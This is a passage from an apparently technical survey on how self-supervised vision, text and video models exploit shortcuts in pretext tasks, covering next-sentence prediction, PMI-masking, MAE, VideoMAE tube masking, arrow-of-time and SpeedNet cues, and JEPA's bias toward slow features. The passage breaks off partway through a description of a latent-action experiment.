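Encoders may also fail to detect false details. Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, added one false detail to a correct short description. The original CLIP scored the correct version higher only 34.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fine-tuning CLIP to tell correct phrases from slightly altered ones raised that figure to 76.4%, or 67.2% when a different language model had written the false details.

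Delisle and Perona (2026) tested 22 image-caption encoders on *CompoSET*, a benchmark of synthetic scenes. Each test has two pictures that differ in one detail, such as the colour of a tin, and a caption for each. A model passes if both correct pairings score higher than both wrong ones, which would happen one time in six with random scores. All 22 encoders passed no more often than that. Encoders that hardly register the detail would be expected to score below chance. If a similarity were just a score for the picture plus a score for the caption, the two correct pairings would have the same total as the two wrong ones, so the model could never pass.

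Earlier results were more encouraging. *Long Story Short* (2025) found that SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP 2, did about as well on long captions as models trained on them, and performed strongly on Winoground, another test of how words combine. Delisle and Perona object that the paired pictures in Winoground differ in many ways, so a model can often match them to their captions without using the detail being tested.

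The encoders may still retain some of the details. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) gave SigLIP 2 a similar test in which the difference was the colour of objects. SigLIP 2 passed 2.8% of the time when the researchers compared whole pictures with whole captions, but 95.4% when they compared parts of the picture with parts of the caption. SigLIP 2 can evidently recognise colours, but its vector for a whole scene does not reliably record which object has which colour. The same method did not help with size, where the pass rate stayed below 9%.

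None of these tests of newer encoders shows that an easier feature suppressed the missing detail. A single vector may be unable to hold so many relations, as theoretical work cited by Delisle and Perona argues, or the training captions may seldom mention them. Mentioning a detail more often may not be enough for an encoder to capture it. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) studied encoders for sound and text and found that adding data that explicitly described a suppressed attribute did not restore it, but changing the structure of the training collection did.

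## Topic matching and copying from neighbours in text and masked-image tasks

A program can also make pretext tasks from text alone. It can hide some words and train a network to restore them, or pair two passages and train the network to judge whether one follows the other. The hiding task works with patches of an image or video too. A network may be able to solve these tasks by comparing the passages' topics or by copying from whatever lies next to the gap.

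### Judging whether one passage follows another

BERT is a transformer that represents each word using the words on both sides of it. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained it on 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. They trained it to restore hidden words and to do next-sentence prediction, which they added because question answering and similar downstream tasks depend on how two passages relate.

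Each training example pairs a passage from a document with a second passage. Half the time, the second passage is the text that comes next, and otherwise it is a random passage from the corpus. The network classifies each pair as consecutive or not, and the finished BERT was right 97% to 98% of the time.

A random passage usually comes from another document, so it has a different topic. If the first passage explains how glaciers form, the real continuation will probably mention ice or snow, while a random passage might be about a tennis player. A network can tell them apart by vocabulary, without following how one sentence leads to the next. Doersch and colleagues had rejected a similar task with swapped image patches for the same kind of reason.

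Devlin and colleagues reported that the task was useful. When they left it out, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 84.9% on QNLI, which tests whether a sentence answers a question, and scores on four other benchmarks fell by 0.1 to 0.6 points. In *RoBERTa* (2019), Liu, Ott and colleagues retrained BERT with four kinds of input and got a different result. In the table, SQuAD 2.0 tests finding answers in a paragraph, MNLI tests whether one sentence follows logically from another, and RACE uses reading comprehension questions from English exams.

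| Input | Next-sentence prediction | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two passages | Yes | 78.7 | 84.0 | 64.2 |
| Two single sentences | Yes | 76.2 | 82.9 | 63.0 |
| Continuous text, may run into the next document | No | 79.1 | 84.7 | 64.8 |
| Continuous text from one document | No | 79.7 | 84.7 | 65.6 |

Both versions without next-sentence prediction did slightly better than the original format. Liu and colleagues suggest that the 2018 experiment may have dropped the task but kept the paired passages. Half of the inputs would then have joined two unrelated texts, leaving less useful context for predicting hidden words. Their own comparison changes the inputs and the task together, so it shows that BERT can do without next-sentence prediction, but not that the task itself is worthless.

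### Swapping two consecutive passages

Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALBERT*, argued that next-sentence prediction mixes recognising a change of topic with recognising whether a text is coherent. Topic is easier to learn, and restoring hidden words already teaches much of it. They therefore replaced the task with sentence-order prediction, which still uses two consecutive passages as a positive pair but reverses their order to make a negative pair.

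Both kinds of pair now contain the same words from the same document, so topic, vocabulary and style don't help to tell them apart. For example, if one passage is "Snow builds up over many winters" and the next is "Its weight then presses the lower layers into ice", the network has to detect that "its" and "then" refer back to something.

To find out what each task teaches, Lan and colleagues tested networks on both tasks, including the one they had not trained on:

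| Extra task in pretraining | Next-sentence accuracy (%) | Sentence-order accuracy (%) | Average of five downstream benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 53.3 | 79.0 |
| Next-sentence prediction | 90.5 | 52.0 | 79.2 |
| Sentence-order prediction | 78.9 | 86.5 | 80.1 |

A network that checks only the topic will classify two passages on the same topic as consecutive in either order, so it will be right about half the time on sentence order. The network trained on next-sentence prediction scored 52.0% on this task, which is good evidence that it relied on topic. The network trained on sentence order scored 78.9% on next-sentence prediction, presumably because a random passage also breaks the flow of the text.

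This shortcut did little damage. Adding next-sentence prediction raised the downstream average by 0.2 points, so the effort put into the task was mostly wasted. The networks were also trained to restore hidden words, which the topic cue did not make trivial. Compared with next-sentence prediction, sentence-order prediction helped most with reading comprehension, raising SQuAD 2.0 from 77.2 to 80.0 and RACE from 62.3 to 64.0. It did worse on SST-2, a single-sentence sentiment benchmark (90.3 against 91.1).

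### Split words and fixed phrases

BERT's other task hides a random 15% of the tokens. A token is a word or, for rarer words, a piece of one. *PMI-Masking* (Levine, Lenz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "eigenvalue", split into "e", "igen", "val" and "ue". If the task hides only "igen", the network can restore it from the other three pieces and ignore the rest of the sentence.

The network can often fill in a hidden piece of a word from the pieces that remain visible. When the program hides "igen", the other three pieces all stay visible with a probability of 0.85³, or 61%. The network has to infer the whole word from the rest of the sentence only when the program hides all four pieces, which happens with a probability of 0.15⁴, or about once in 2,000 appearances of the word.

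Whole-word masking, a later version of BERT's task, always hides all the pieces of a chosen word. To compare the two methods, Levine and colleagues reduced the vocabulary, which splits more words into pieces. These are the scores on SQuAD 2.0:

| Vocabulary | Tokens per word | Random tokens hidden | Whole words hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1.08 | 79.3 | 79.7 |
| 10,000 | 1.22 | 77.8 | 79.5 |
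| 2,000 | 2.06 | 72.8 | 77.6 |

The easy completions probably account for most of the loss, since random masking lost 6.5 points and whole-word masking only 2.1. A smaller vocabulary also means less text fits into a fixed-length input, but that should hurt both methods.

With the usual vocabulary of 30,000, few words are split, and whole-word masking gains only 0.4 points. However, fixed phrases cause the same problem, and there are millions of them. For example, a model can restore "Lumpur" after "Kuala" as easily as "igen" inside "eigenvalue".

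### Finding phrases to hide together

Levine and colleagues identify such phrases by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(a, b) = \log \frac{p(ab)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two words, $ab$ is the pair, and $p$ is the frequency of a word or pair in the corpus. A common pair can score lower than a rarer one. "Book is" appears 34,772 times in BERT's training text but ranks about 760,000th among word pairs by this score, while "boolean algebra" appears 849 times and ranks about 16,000th.

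For longer phrases, dividing by the frequencies of the single words gives misleading results. "Kuala Lumpur is" scores highly only because of its first two words. The researchers therefore consider every way of cutting a phrase into shorter parts and keep the lowest score:

$$\text{PMI}_n(g) = \min_{\sigma} \log \frac{p(g)}{\prod_{s \in \sigma} p(s)}$$

where $g$ is a phrase of $n$ words, $\sigma$ is one way of cutting it and $s$ stands for each of the resulting parts. Suppose that "Kuala", "Lumpur" and "Kuala Lumpur" each have a frequency of one in a million, "is" has one in a hundred, and both "Lumpur is" and the whole phrase have one in a hundred million.

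1. Cutting the phrase into three single words gives a ratio of $10^{-8}/(10^{-6} \cdot 10^{-6} \cdot 10^{-2}) = 10^6$, and a score of 13.8.
2. Cutting it into "Kuala" and "Lumpur is" gives $10^{-8}/(10^{-6} \cdot 10^{-8}) = 10^6$, and again 13.8.
3. Cutting it into "Kuala Lumpur" and "is" gives $10^{-8}/(10^{-6} \cdot 10^{-2}) = 1$, and a score of 0.

The lowest score is 0, so the three words do not belong together. In the real corpus, the change moved "Kuala Lumpur is" down from about 43,000th place among three-word phrases to 1.6 millionth, and "editor in chief" up from 210,000th to 33,000th.

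PMI-masking still hides 15% of the tokens, but treats 800,000 high-ranking phrases of two to five words as single units. About half of the tokens in the corpus belong to one. After a million training steps, the results were as follows:

| What the program hides | SQuAD 2.0 | RACE (test set) | Perplexity on single tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 79.6 | 66.2 | 2.96 |
| Random spans of words | 80.3 | 66.9 | 4.30 |
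| Phrases chosen by PMI | 81.4 | 68.4 | 21.85 |

PMI-masking reached the final SQuAD score of random-span masking, the best earlier method, in about half as many training steps. After 2.4 million steps on the same text, random-span masking nearly caught up on the SQuAD development set. With more training text, PMI-masking led again, scoring 84.9 on the test set against 83.3 for random-span masking.

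The last column shows how well each model restores one hidden token when everything else is visible. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The PMI-masking model had the worst perplexity but did best on both downstream tasks. As with jigsaws, performance on the easier pretext task was a poor guide to the quality of the representation. The perplexity comparison is somewhat unfair to PMI-masking, which by design gives the model little training in completing a phrase from its other words.

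Some recent models still mask random tokens rather than whole words. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish encoder, reports that only 41% of its training text came from split words and concludes that whole-word masking could not help enough to justify a test. That seems hasty. If 41% of the tokens come from split words, there are at least 1.26 tokens per word, which is more than the 1.22 at which Levine and colleagues measured a gain of 1.7 points. Turkish might behave differently from English, but a count of split words can't show whether it does.

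*Entropy-aware Masking for Masked Language Modeling* (2026) selects tokens to mask without using a list of phrases. One of its strategies hides the 15% of tokens the model is most uncertain about, and another alternates between the most and the least uncertain tokens.

### How much text to hide

Hiding more words would also remove some of the neighbours that reveal the answer. Several earlier studies recommended hiding more than 15%, especially for large models. Park, Lee and Kang (2026) point out in *UltraBERT* that those studies trained on only 10 to 100 billion tokens. A higher masking ratio makes training converge faster, so it can look better in a short run even if it eventually leads to a worse model.

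They trained models of three sizes on one to five trillion tokens, long enough for downstream scores to stop improving. At every size, scores on GLUE (a collection of language benchmarks) and SQuAD 2.0 fell as more text was hidden, but document retrieval improved and was best with 50% hidden. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) had already found signs of the decline in benchmark scores. Its model with 210 million parameters scored 64.4 on SQuAD 2.0 with 20% of the text hidden and 58.5 with 50% hidden.

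Park and colleagues train on a mix of inputs, some with 5% of the tokens hidden and others with 50%, and give each kind its own output layer. The resulting model scored 89.4 on GLUE and 45.1 on the retrieval benchmark BEIR, about as good as the best single ratio for each benchmark (89.5 with 6% hidden and 45.0 with 50%). Drawing the ratio at random between 5% and 50% was no better than always hiding 30%.

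These results are evidence against hiding more text as a general remedy for shortcuts. Most words are hard to guess even when their neighbours are visible, and hiding more of the sentence removes context that a network needs to understand it. Choosing better units to mask, as PMI-masking does, removes the easy completions without hiding more text.

### Filling in missing patches

Photographs are far more repetitive than text. If a patch of blue sky is missing, a network can fill it in by continuing the blue around it, without knowing what the picture shows. It can extend a table edge or a brick pattern in the same way, much as it can match tile borders in a jigsaw task when there are no gaps between the tiles.

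He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, dealt with this by hiding most of the picture. Their method, MAE, works as follows:

1. The program divides a picture into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removes 75% of them at random.
2. The encoder, a vision transformer, processes only the patches that remain.
3. A smaller network, the decoder, receives the encoder's output and a placeholder for each missing patch, and predicts the missing pixels.
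4. The loss is the mean squared error over the missing patches. After pretraining, engineers discard the decoder.

A rough calculation shows why the masking ratio matters. A patch away from the picture's edge has four direct neighbours. If the program hid 15% of the patches, as BERT does with tokens, all four neighbours of a missing patch would be visible 52% of the time. With 75% hidden, all four are visible only 0.4% of the time, and 32% of missing patches have no visible direct neighbour.

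In linear evaluation on ImageNet, accuracy rose steadily from 54.6% at the lowest masking ratio to 73.5% at 75%. Fine-tuning was much less sensitive to the ratio, and anything from 40% to 80% worked well. An encoder that has learned mostly to interpolate therefore seems to be a reasonable starting point for further training, but its representations are much less useful without that training.

The best masking ratio was similar for satellite images. *WaveMAE* (2025) compared 60%, 75% and 90% across several downstream tasks and found 75% the most consistent. Masking 60% worked well for mapping burn scars but was worse on most other tasks, while 90% was generally slightly weaker than 75%.

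### Which patches to hide

He and colleagues also varied the pattern of the missing patches:

| Pattern | Share hidden (%) | Linear evaluation (%) | Fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random patches | 75 | 73.5 | 84.9 |
| Large blocks | 50 | 72.3 | 83.9 |
| Large blocks | 75 | 63.9 | 82.8 |
| Regular grid | 75 | 66.0 | 84.0 |

The grid keeps one patch in every four, so nearly every missing patch touches a visible one, at least at a corner. This made the task easier, and the network produced sharper reconstructions and had a lower training loss, but it learned worse representations. Removing 75% of the patches in large blocks made the task harder than removing them at random, and also led to worse representations. Noroozi and Favaro had similarly found that a network learned less from jigsaw puzzles that were very easy or ambiguous.

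The best masking pattern also depends on what the network predicts. I-JEPA, a related method, predicts representations of the missing patches instead of their pixels. A second, slowly updated encoder, like the one in BYOL, produces these representations from the whole picture. I-JEPA removes four large rectangles, and *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Lowe, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) reports that even slight changes to this pattern can lower accuracy by more than 10%.

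Lowe and colleagues trained MAE to predict outputs from a hidden layer of such a second encoder. When random patches were masked, training collapsed completely if the target was the fourth layer or deeper. Masking large rectangles instead made training stable. This is probably because deeper layers combine information from across the picture, so neighbouring patches have more similar representations there than in the early layers. A visible neighbour then reveals more of the target, and a larger area has to be masked to prevent copying. He and colleagues' finding that random patches work best may therefore apply only to predicting pixels.

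### Withholding a cue instead of distorting it

Many remedies for shortcuts in other pretext tasks distort the input, for example by changing its colours. Colour distortion discourages a network from representing colour, even if a later task needs it. Masking instead hides different patches each time, so the encoder eventually processes every part of the picture in its original form.

MAE does not need colour distortion. Adding it to random cropping lowered linear evaluation accuracy from 73.5% to 71.9%, whereas removing it from SimCLR lowered accuracy by more than 20 points. Kaiming He and colleagues conclude that the role of augmentation is filled mainly by random masking. But cropping still helps, since MAE without any augmentation scored 65.7% in linear evaluation, though it reached 84.0% after fine-tuning.

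Sentence-order prediction also leaves the text undistorted and the topic visible. The topic is the same for both possible answers, so it no longer helps the model choose between them.

### Copying from other frames of a video

Video allows another shortcut because consecutive frames are often almost identical. If a wall is missing from one frame, a network can copy it from the next. Tong, Song and colleagues (2022) warned in *VideoMAE* that a network could learn such "shortcut" features instead of what happens in the video. They adapted MAE to 16-frame clips, using blocks of 16 by 16 pixels that span two frames, so each place in the picture has eight blocks over time.

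If 75% of the blocks are hidden at random and nothing moves, the probability that the network can copy a missing block from at least one of the seven other blocks at the same position is 1 − 0.75⁷, or 87%. Even with 90% hidden, the probability is 52%. Tong and colleagues therefore hide the same places in every frame, which they call tube masking. A motionless object behind the mask then stays hidden throughout, so the network has to infer it from the rest of the scene.

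They pretrained and fine-tuned on two video datasets. Something-Something V2 has 174 categories defined largely by motion, while many Kinetics-400 videos can be recognised from the scene.

| Masking | Share hidden (%) | Something-Something V2 (%) | Kinetics-400 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same places in every frame | 75 | 68.0 | 79.8 |
| Same places in every frame | 90 | 69.6 | 80.0 |
| Random blocks | 90 | 68.3 | 79.5 |
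| Whole frames | 87.5 | 61.5 | 76.5 |

Tong and colleagues found that hiding more of the video raised accuracy on Something-Something V2 by 1.6 points. Hiding the same places in every frame (tube masking) instead of random ones raised it by 1.3 points, and hiding whole frames did much worse than either. The differences were smaller on Kinetics-400, which they attribute to motion mattering less there. *Image Classifiers are Efficient Self-Supervised Video Representation Learners* (2026), which arranges the frames of a clip into one large image, also found that tube masking improved accuracy by about one point over random masking.

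Tube masking works best for things that stay still. When an object or the camera moves, something masked in one frame may be visible in the next, and the network can still copy it if it can follow the movement.

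## Black bars, camera motion and static backgrounds in video tasks

A network can fill in masked parts of a video by copying from nearby frames, because little changes between them. Other video tasks, such as predicting the order of frames or their playback speed, depend on those changes. Researchers designed these tasks to teach networks how people and objects move, but cameras, editing and file compression also leave time-dependent traces. When the task is to predict what comes next, a network can also do well by representing only the parts of the scene that stay the same.

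### Telling whether a clip runs forwards or backwards

Wei, Lim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Using the Arrow of Time*, trained a network to classify clips as playing forwards or backwards. Many events reveal the direction, since water falls and people mostly walk forwards. The network received every clip in both directions, so guessing would be right half the time. Its only input was optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves between frames.

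"Learning and Using the Arrow of Time" tested three cues that have nothing to do with the events in a clip: black bars, camera motion and compression. The tests of black bars and camera motion used UCF101, a collection of videos showing 101 kinds of human action. About 46% of these videos have black bars around the picture, and 73% have significant camera motion.

Compression leaves black bars slightly uneven, with faint brightness values that change over time. These changes produce different optical flow when the video plays forward than when it plays in reverse. When Wei and colleagues set the bars to pure black, accuracy fell from 98% to 90%.

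To see what the network used after that, they took the thousand test clips it classified most confidently, sorted them into 20 clusters by their features in the network's last layers, and estimated the camera motion in each clip. In some clusters the camera consistently tilted down, and in others it zoomed in. Such patterns reveal the direction of playback because a zoom-in played backwards looks like a zoom-out, which is presumably rarer. On a subset of videos that software could stabilise, removing the camera motion lowered accuracy from 88% to 75%.

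Compression could matter because H.264, the format of most online videos, often stores a frame as a set of changes from earlier frames. Wei and colleagues collected 16,900 shots that had never gone through such compression, then made two sets of H.264 copies, one encoded forwards and the other backwards. A network that relied on compression traces would do well on clips encoded in the same direction as its training clips and badly on the others. All nine combinations of training and test data gave accuracies between 58.1% and 59.1%, and they concluded that H.264 leaves no significant cue. However, this network received only optical flow, and one that receives the pixels might still detect a trace.

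Removing the bars and the camera motion greatly reduced the amount of data, because many videos could not be stabilised or had too little motion. About 1.7 million Flickr videos became 147,000 usable clips, and 266,000 videos from Kinetics, another collection of human-action videos, became 58,000. Networks trained on the cleaned clips identified the direction 81% of the time on Flickr and 79% on Kinetics, compared with 81% and 83% for people.

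The task also worked as pretraining. A network pretrained to predict the direction of cleaned UCF101 clips, then fine-tuned to recognise the actions in UCF101, reached 86.3% accuracy, compared with 79.3% when training started from random weights and 84.1% after pretraining on ImageNet's human labels. The paper states that pretraining on Flickr and Kinetics clips also beat both alternatives, but in its results this holds only when some layers stay frozen. With every layer fine-tuned, Flickr pretraining tied with ImageNet (84.1%) and Kinetics pretraining scored almost the same as random weights (79.4%).

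Wei and colleagues did not fine-tune a network pretrained with the bars and camera motion left in. Their experiments therefore show how much these cues helped with the pretext task, but not how much they harmed the representation.

### Shuffled frames and space-time puzzles

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Sorting Sequences*, trained a network to sort up to four shuffled frames into the correct order. Four frames have 24 orders, but many actions, such as opening and closing a door, make sense both forwards and backwards, so the researchers counted each order and its reverse as one answer, which left 12.

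They took an 80-pixel patch from the same place in each frame, and worried that the network could sort the patches just by aligning them. If an edge drifts steadily to the right, the network can use its position to order the patches without recognising the object. They shifted each patch at random by up to five pixels horizontally and vertically to prevent this. To remove colour cues, they picked one colour channel in each frame at random and copied it over the other two. This resembles the colour dropping that Doersch and colleagues used to counter colour fringes from the lens.

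The random shifts raised fine-tuned accuracy on UCF101 only from 56.5% to 57.3%. Copying one channel worked better than using grey images, swapping channels or dropping them. The choice of frames mattered far more. Patches with a lot of motion gave 57.3%, while randomly selected ones gave 47.2%, about the same as no pretraining. Many of the random patches showed static parts of the scene, so no network could have sorted them. Requiring the motion to keep the same direction made the task too simple and lowered accuracy to 52.6%.

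Kim, Cho and Kweon (2019), in *Self-Supervised Video Representation Learning with Space-Time Cubic Puzzles*, extended the jigsaw to blocks of video. They divided each clip into a grid of two by two cells in space and four in time, took four blocks that were neighbours either in space or in time, and trained a network to restore their arrangement. They added their precautions one at a time and fine-tuned each network on UCF101:

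| Precautions | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 58.7 |
| One colour channel copied over the others | 61.5 |
| Also random shifts in space and time | 63.9 |
| Also upside-down clips, which the network has to identify | 65.8 |

Without pretraining, the same network reached 42.4%, so the puzzle was useful even with no precautions. Kim and colleagues copied the channel so that the network could not use lens fringes, and shifted the blocks so that it could not match their borders. They don't report how well each network solved the puzzle, so some of the improvement could come from more varied training data rather than from blocking these cues.

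### Detecting sped-up video

In *SpeedNet*, Benaim, Ephrat and colleagues (2020) trained a network to detect whether a clip plays at normal speed or about twice that. They made the fast clips by dropping frames, which can leave traces in the video's compression pattern. For example, if a file stores a complete picture at regular intervals and only the changes in between, dropping every other frame halves the interval between complete pictures.

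They used three defences:

- The program resizes each clip at random to between 64 and 336 pixels, which blurs compression artefacts. It also changes how many pixels an object moves, so the network can't rely on the size of the motion.
- It varies the speeds, using 1 to 1.2 times the original for normal clips and 1.7 to 2.2 times for fast ones.
- It puts the normal and fast versions of each clip in the same training batch.

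To check whether the defences worked, the researchers also tested the network on Need for Speed, a set of 100 videos filmed at 240 frames per second. They made both versions of each video by skipping frames, keeping every tenth for normal speed and every twentieth for double speed, so the traces from Kinetics are absent.

| Defences | Accuracy on Kinetics (%) | Accuracy on Need for Speed (%) |
|---|---|---|
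| None | 96.9 | 57.4 |
| Resizing | 90.0 | 57.7 |
| Resizing and varied speeds | 88.2 | 59.3 |
| All three | 75.6 | 73.6 |

The network without defences would have looked better in a held-out test on Kinetics alone, but it did little better than guessing on the other videos. Using both versions of a clip in one batch made by far the largest difference, though Benaim and colleagues don't explain why. They did not want perfect accuracy, because some clips are ambiguous. A slow walk at double speed looks like a brisk walk, and a clip with no movement looks the same at any speed.

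After fine-tuning on UCF101, the network pretrained with all three defences reached 81.1%, compared with 73.8% for a network trained from random weights. Again, there is no score for a network pretrained without the defences.

### Labelling every frame

Dave, Jenni and Shah (2023), in *No More Shortcuts*, measured the effect on downstream tasks. They argued that earlier temporal tasks were too easy, because the network gave only one answer per clip, and that networks could solve them by comparing a small part of the picture across frames.

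They therefore trained a network to label every frame. In one task, the network has to find the frames in a sequence that come from the wrong moment. In the other, the playback speed changes within the clip, and the network has to identify whether each step is at one, four or eight times normal speed. The network consists of an image encoder pretrained by contrastive learning and a transformer that combines the encoder's outputs for eight frames.

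To test for the shortcut, they trained one network on whole frames of 224 by 224 pixels and another on patches of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the frame. They did this once with the same random crop for every frame, which was the usual practice, and once with a separate crop for each frame.

| Task | Cropping | Whole frames | Small patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding misplaced frames (mean average precision, %) | Same for every frame | 87.6 | 78.2 |
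| | Separate for each frame | 84.1 | 26.1 |
| Identifying speed (accuracy, %) | Same for every frame | 57.9 | 52.3 |
| | Separate for each frame | 56.8 | 33.1 |

When every frame had the same crop, a small patch was nearly enough to solve both tasks. The edge of a moving sleeve, for example, shifts slightly from frame to frame, so a misplaced frame makes it jump. When each frame was cropped separately, the same spot in the input showed a different part of the scene each time, and comparing the patch across frames no longer worked. The patch network then did about as well as guessing on both tasks (a quarter of the frames are misplaced on average, and there are three speeds), while the network that saw the whole frame did only slightly worse than before.

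Removing the shortcut also improved the representations. In linear evaluation on UCF101, further contrastive training on video without the temporal tasks gave 85.3%. Adding both tasks raised this to 87.8% with the same crop for every frame and 89.9% with separate crops. On HMDB51, a smaller collection of actions, the scores were 52.4%, 55.6% and 58.7%. With the shortcut available, the temporal tasks gave only about half the gain they gave without it. The benefit of separate crops probably did not come only from extra variety, because the contrastive network had them too.

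Labelling each frame instead of the whole clip made the tasks harder. Accuracy fell from 99% to 87% on frame order and from 96% to 55% on speed. In linear evaluation on UCF101, per-frame labels added 2.9 points for the order task and 1.4 points for the speed task. Extra difficulty could also hurt. When misplaced frames came from at most eight frames outside the correct sequence, the network had trouble finding them and scored 88.4% on UCF101, compared with 89.9% when they came from up to 64 frames away. Noroozi and Favaro had also found that ambiguous jigsaws gave worse results.

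With a medium-sized transformer, Dave and colleagues' method scored 91.0% in linear evaluation on UCF101, compared with 84.6% for VideoMAE, which hides the same places in every frame. After fine-tuning, VideoMAE was ahead by 96.1% to 94.2%. Dave and colleagues started from an encoder trained on ImageNet images, so not all of their lead in linear evaluation comes from the temporal tasks.

### Predicting the next representation

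Another pretext task is to predict the next frame of a video. Predicting every pixel forces a network to model details such as leaves in the wind, so some researchers train it to predict the frame's representation instead. In this design, called a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), an encoder turns each frame into a vector, and a predictor uses the current frame's vector, and sometimes the action taken, to predict the next frame's vector.

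The encoder produces the target as well as the input, so it can make the task easier by leaving out whatever is hard to predict. That is useful for the leaves. But Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, showed that it can also leave out the moving objects. One of the losses they studied is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert f(s_{t,i}, a_{t,i}) - s_{t+1,i}\big\rVert_2^2 + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{variance}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{covariance}}$$

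- $s_{t,i}$ is the encoder's vector for frame $t$ of video $i$, and $a_{t,i}$ is the action taken at that point.
- $f$ is the predictor, $N$ is the number of videos in the batch, and $T$ is the number of steps.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{variance}}$ is a penalty for numbers in the vector that vary too little across the batch, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{covariance}}$ is a penalty for numbers that vary together. Both are there to prevent collapse, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights.

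Suppose that each video has random noise in the background, which stays the same throughout that video but differs from other videos. An encoder that copies the noise and ignores everything else gets a perfect score:

1. The noise doesn't change, so $s_{t+1,i} = s_{t,i}$. A predictor that returns its input unchanged has no prediction error.
2. The noise differs between videos, so the vectors vary across the batch and the variance penalty is zero (if the noise is strong enough).
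3. The noise values are independent of one another, so the covariance penalty is zero too.

InfoNCE has the same weakness, because a static background can act as the easy feature in feature suppression. The negatives come from other videos, so the model can identify the right video by its fixed noise, just as it could identify the right picture by its random number in the RandBit experiments.

### A moving dot on a noisy background

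To test whether training leads to this solution, Sobal and colleagues made videos of a dot moving in a square. Each video has 17 frames of 28 by 28 pixels, and the action specifies how far the dot moves at each step. They added a background of random pixels or small photographs, which either stayed fixed within a video or changed in every frame. After pretraining on a million videos, they trained a linear layer to predict the dot's position from the representations.

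All the methods worked without noise and with noise that changed in every frame. With fixed noise, both JEPA methods failed to represent the dot's position, even though the researchers tried 100 settings for each noise type and level. A network trained to reconstruct the pixels still worked when the noise was up to 1.5 times as bright as the dot.

Another experiment used three dots and no noise, with each dot in its own colour channel. The action controlled one dot, another moved unpredictably, and the third stayed still. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the predicted positions, in a square with sides of length 1.

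| Training | Controlled dot | Unpredictable dot | Still dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with variance and covariance penalties | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with InfoNCE | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Reconstructing pixels | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Inferring the action from two frames | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| None (random weights) | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |

The JEPA with penalties was worse than an untrained network at locating the controlled dot, although that dot's movement is perfectly predictable from the action. The InfoNCE version did somewhat better, but its error was still nine times reconstruction's. Training to infer the action instead failed on a still dot, which provides no information about the action.

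Sobal and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy videos, and they tested only two losses. They suggest that a model trained on dashcam video might similarly represent slow, predictable clouds instead of the other traffic.

### Predictable features and how to counter them

*H-JEPA* (2026) points out that the 2022 argument shows only that a degenerate encoder can reach zero loss, not that training prefers it. It extends the argument to cover this preference and other kinds of background, noting that a predictably moving clock or fan is equivalent to a still background in this analysis. According to *Predictive Closure* (2026), the encoder favours sets of features that add little unpredictability. A fixed background adds none, but all the information in a background that changes randomly every frame is unpredictable, so the encoder drops that background in favour of the moving object. The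 paper cites a 2026 experiment in which even a small pattern took up most of the representation when it was fixed within each sequence, but none of it when it was redrawn for every frame.

*Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning in World Action Models* (2026) finds the problem in models that predict how a scene responds to actions. It treats the next representation as a weighted sum of a slow part, a change that depends on the action, and noise. Training can lower the loss by shrinking the weight on the noise, which is often useful, or the weight on the change, which erases the motion. The motion is lost partly because still patches fill most of the frame, and partly because the encoder favours slow features even inside moving patches. The usual penalties against collapse don't prevent either effect.

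*Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) takes its negatives from the same recording as the positive. The background is then the same for every candidate and can't be used to identify the match. Sentence-order prediction removes the topic cue from text in much the same way. With same-recording negatives, training doesn't reward the encoder for representing the background, which would be a drawback if a later task needed it.

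*H-JEPA* adds a second task, inferring the action from two consecutive representations, so that an encoder that ignores motion has a high loss. In the three-dot experiment, an encoder trained only on that task represented the controlled dot but not the still one, so it makes sense to combine the task with prediction. But the task requires recorded actions, which most videos lack.

### Action codes that describe the next frame

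Latent action models are an attempt to recover the actions from video alone. This would let robots learn from the huge number of videos that have no record of what anyone's muscles or motors did. One network, the inverse model $I$, receives two consecutive frames, $o$ and $o'$, and produces a short code $z$. Another, the forward model $F$, receives only the earlier frame and the code, and has to reconstruct the later frame:

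$$z = I(o, o'), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert o' - F(o, z) \rVert_2^2$$

The forward model already has the earlier frame, so the code should only need to contain what changed. After training, engineers use a small set of labelled recordings to translate the codes into real actions, as *Segment to Focus* (2026) describes.

But the code has to convey every change that the forward model can't predict, whether or not the action caused it. If a robot arm moves left while somebody walks past behind it, and the code describes only the arm, the predicted frame will show the walker in the wrong place. If the walker covers more pixels than the arm, describing the walker may lower the loss more. Static backgrounds are less of a problem here than in JEPA training, because the forward model can copy them from the earlier frame.

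Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, proved for linear models that if the background varies enough, every code that minimises the loss depends on the background of the later frame. They also tested LAPA, a nonlinear model, on robot videos, each paired with a version that had the same motion but a different simulated robot. They computed a code from the original's earlier frame and the altered version's later frame, then gave the forward model this code and the original's earlier frame.

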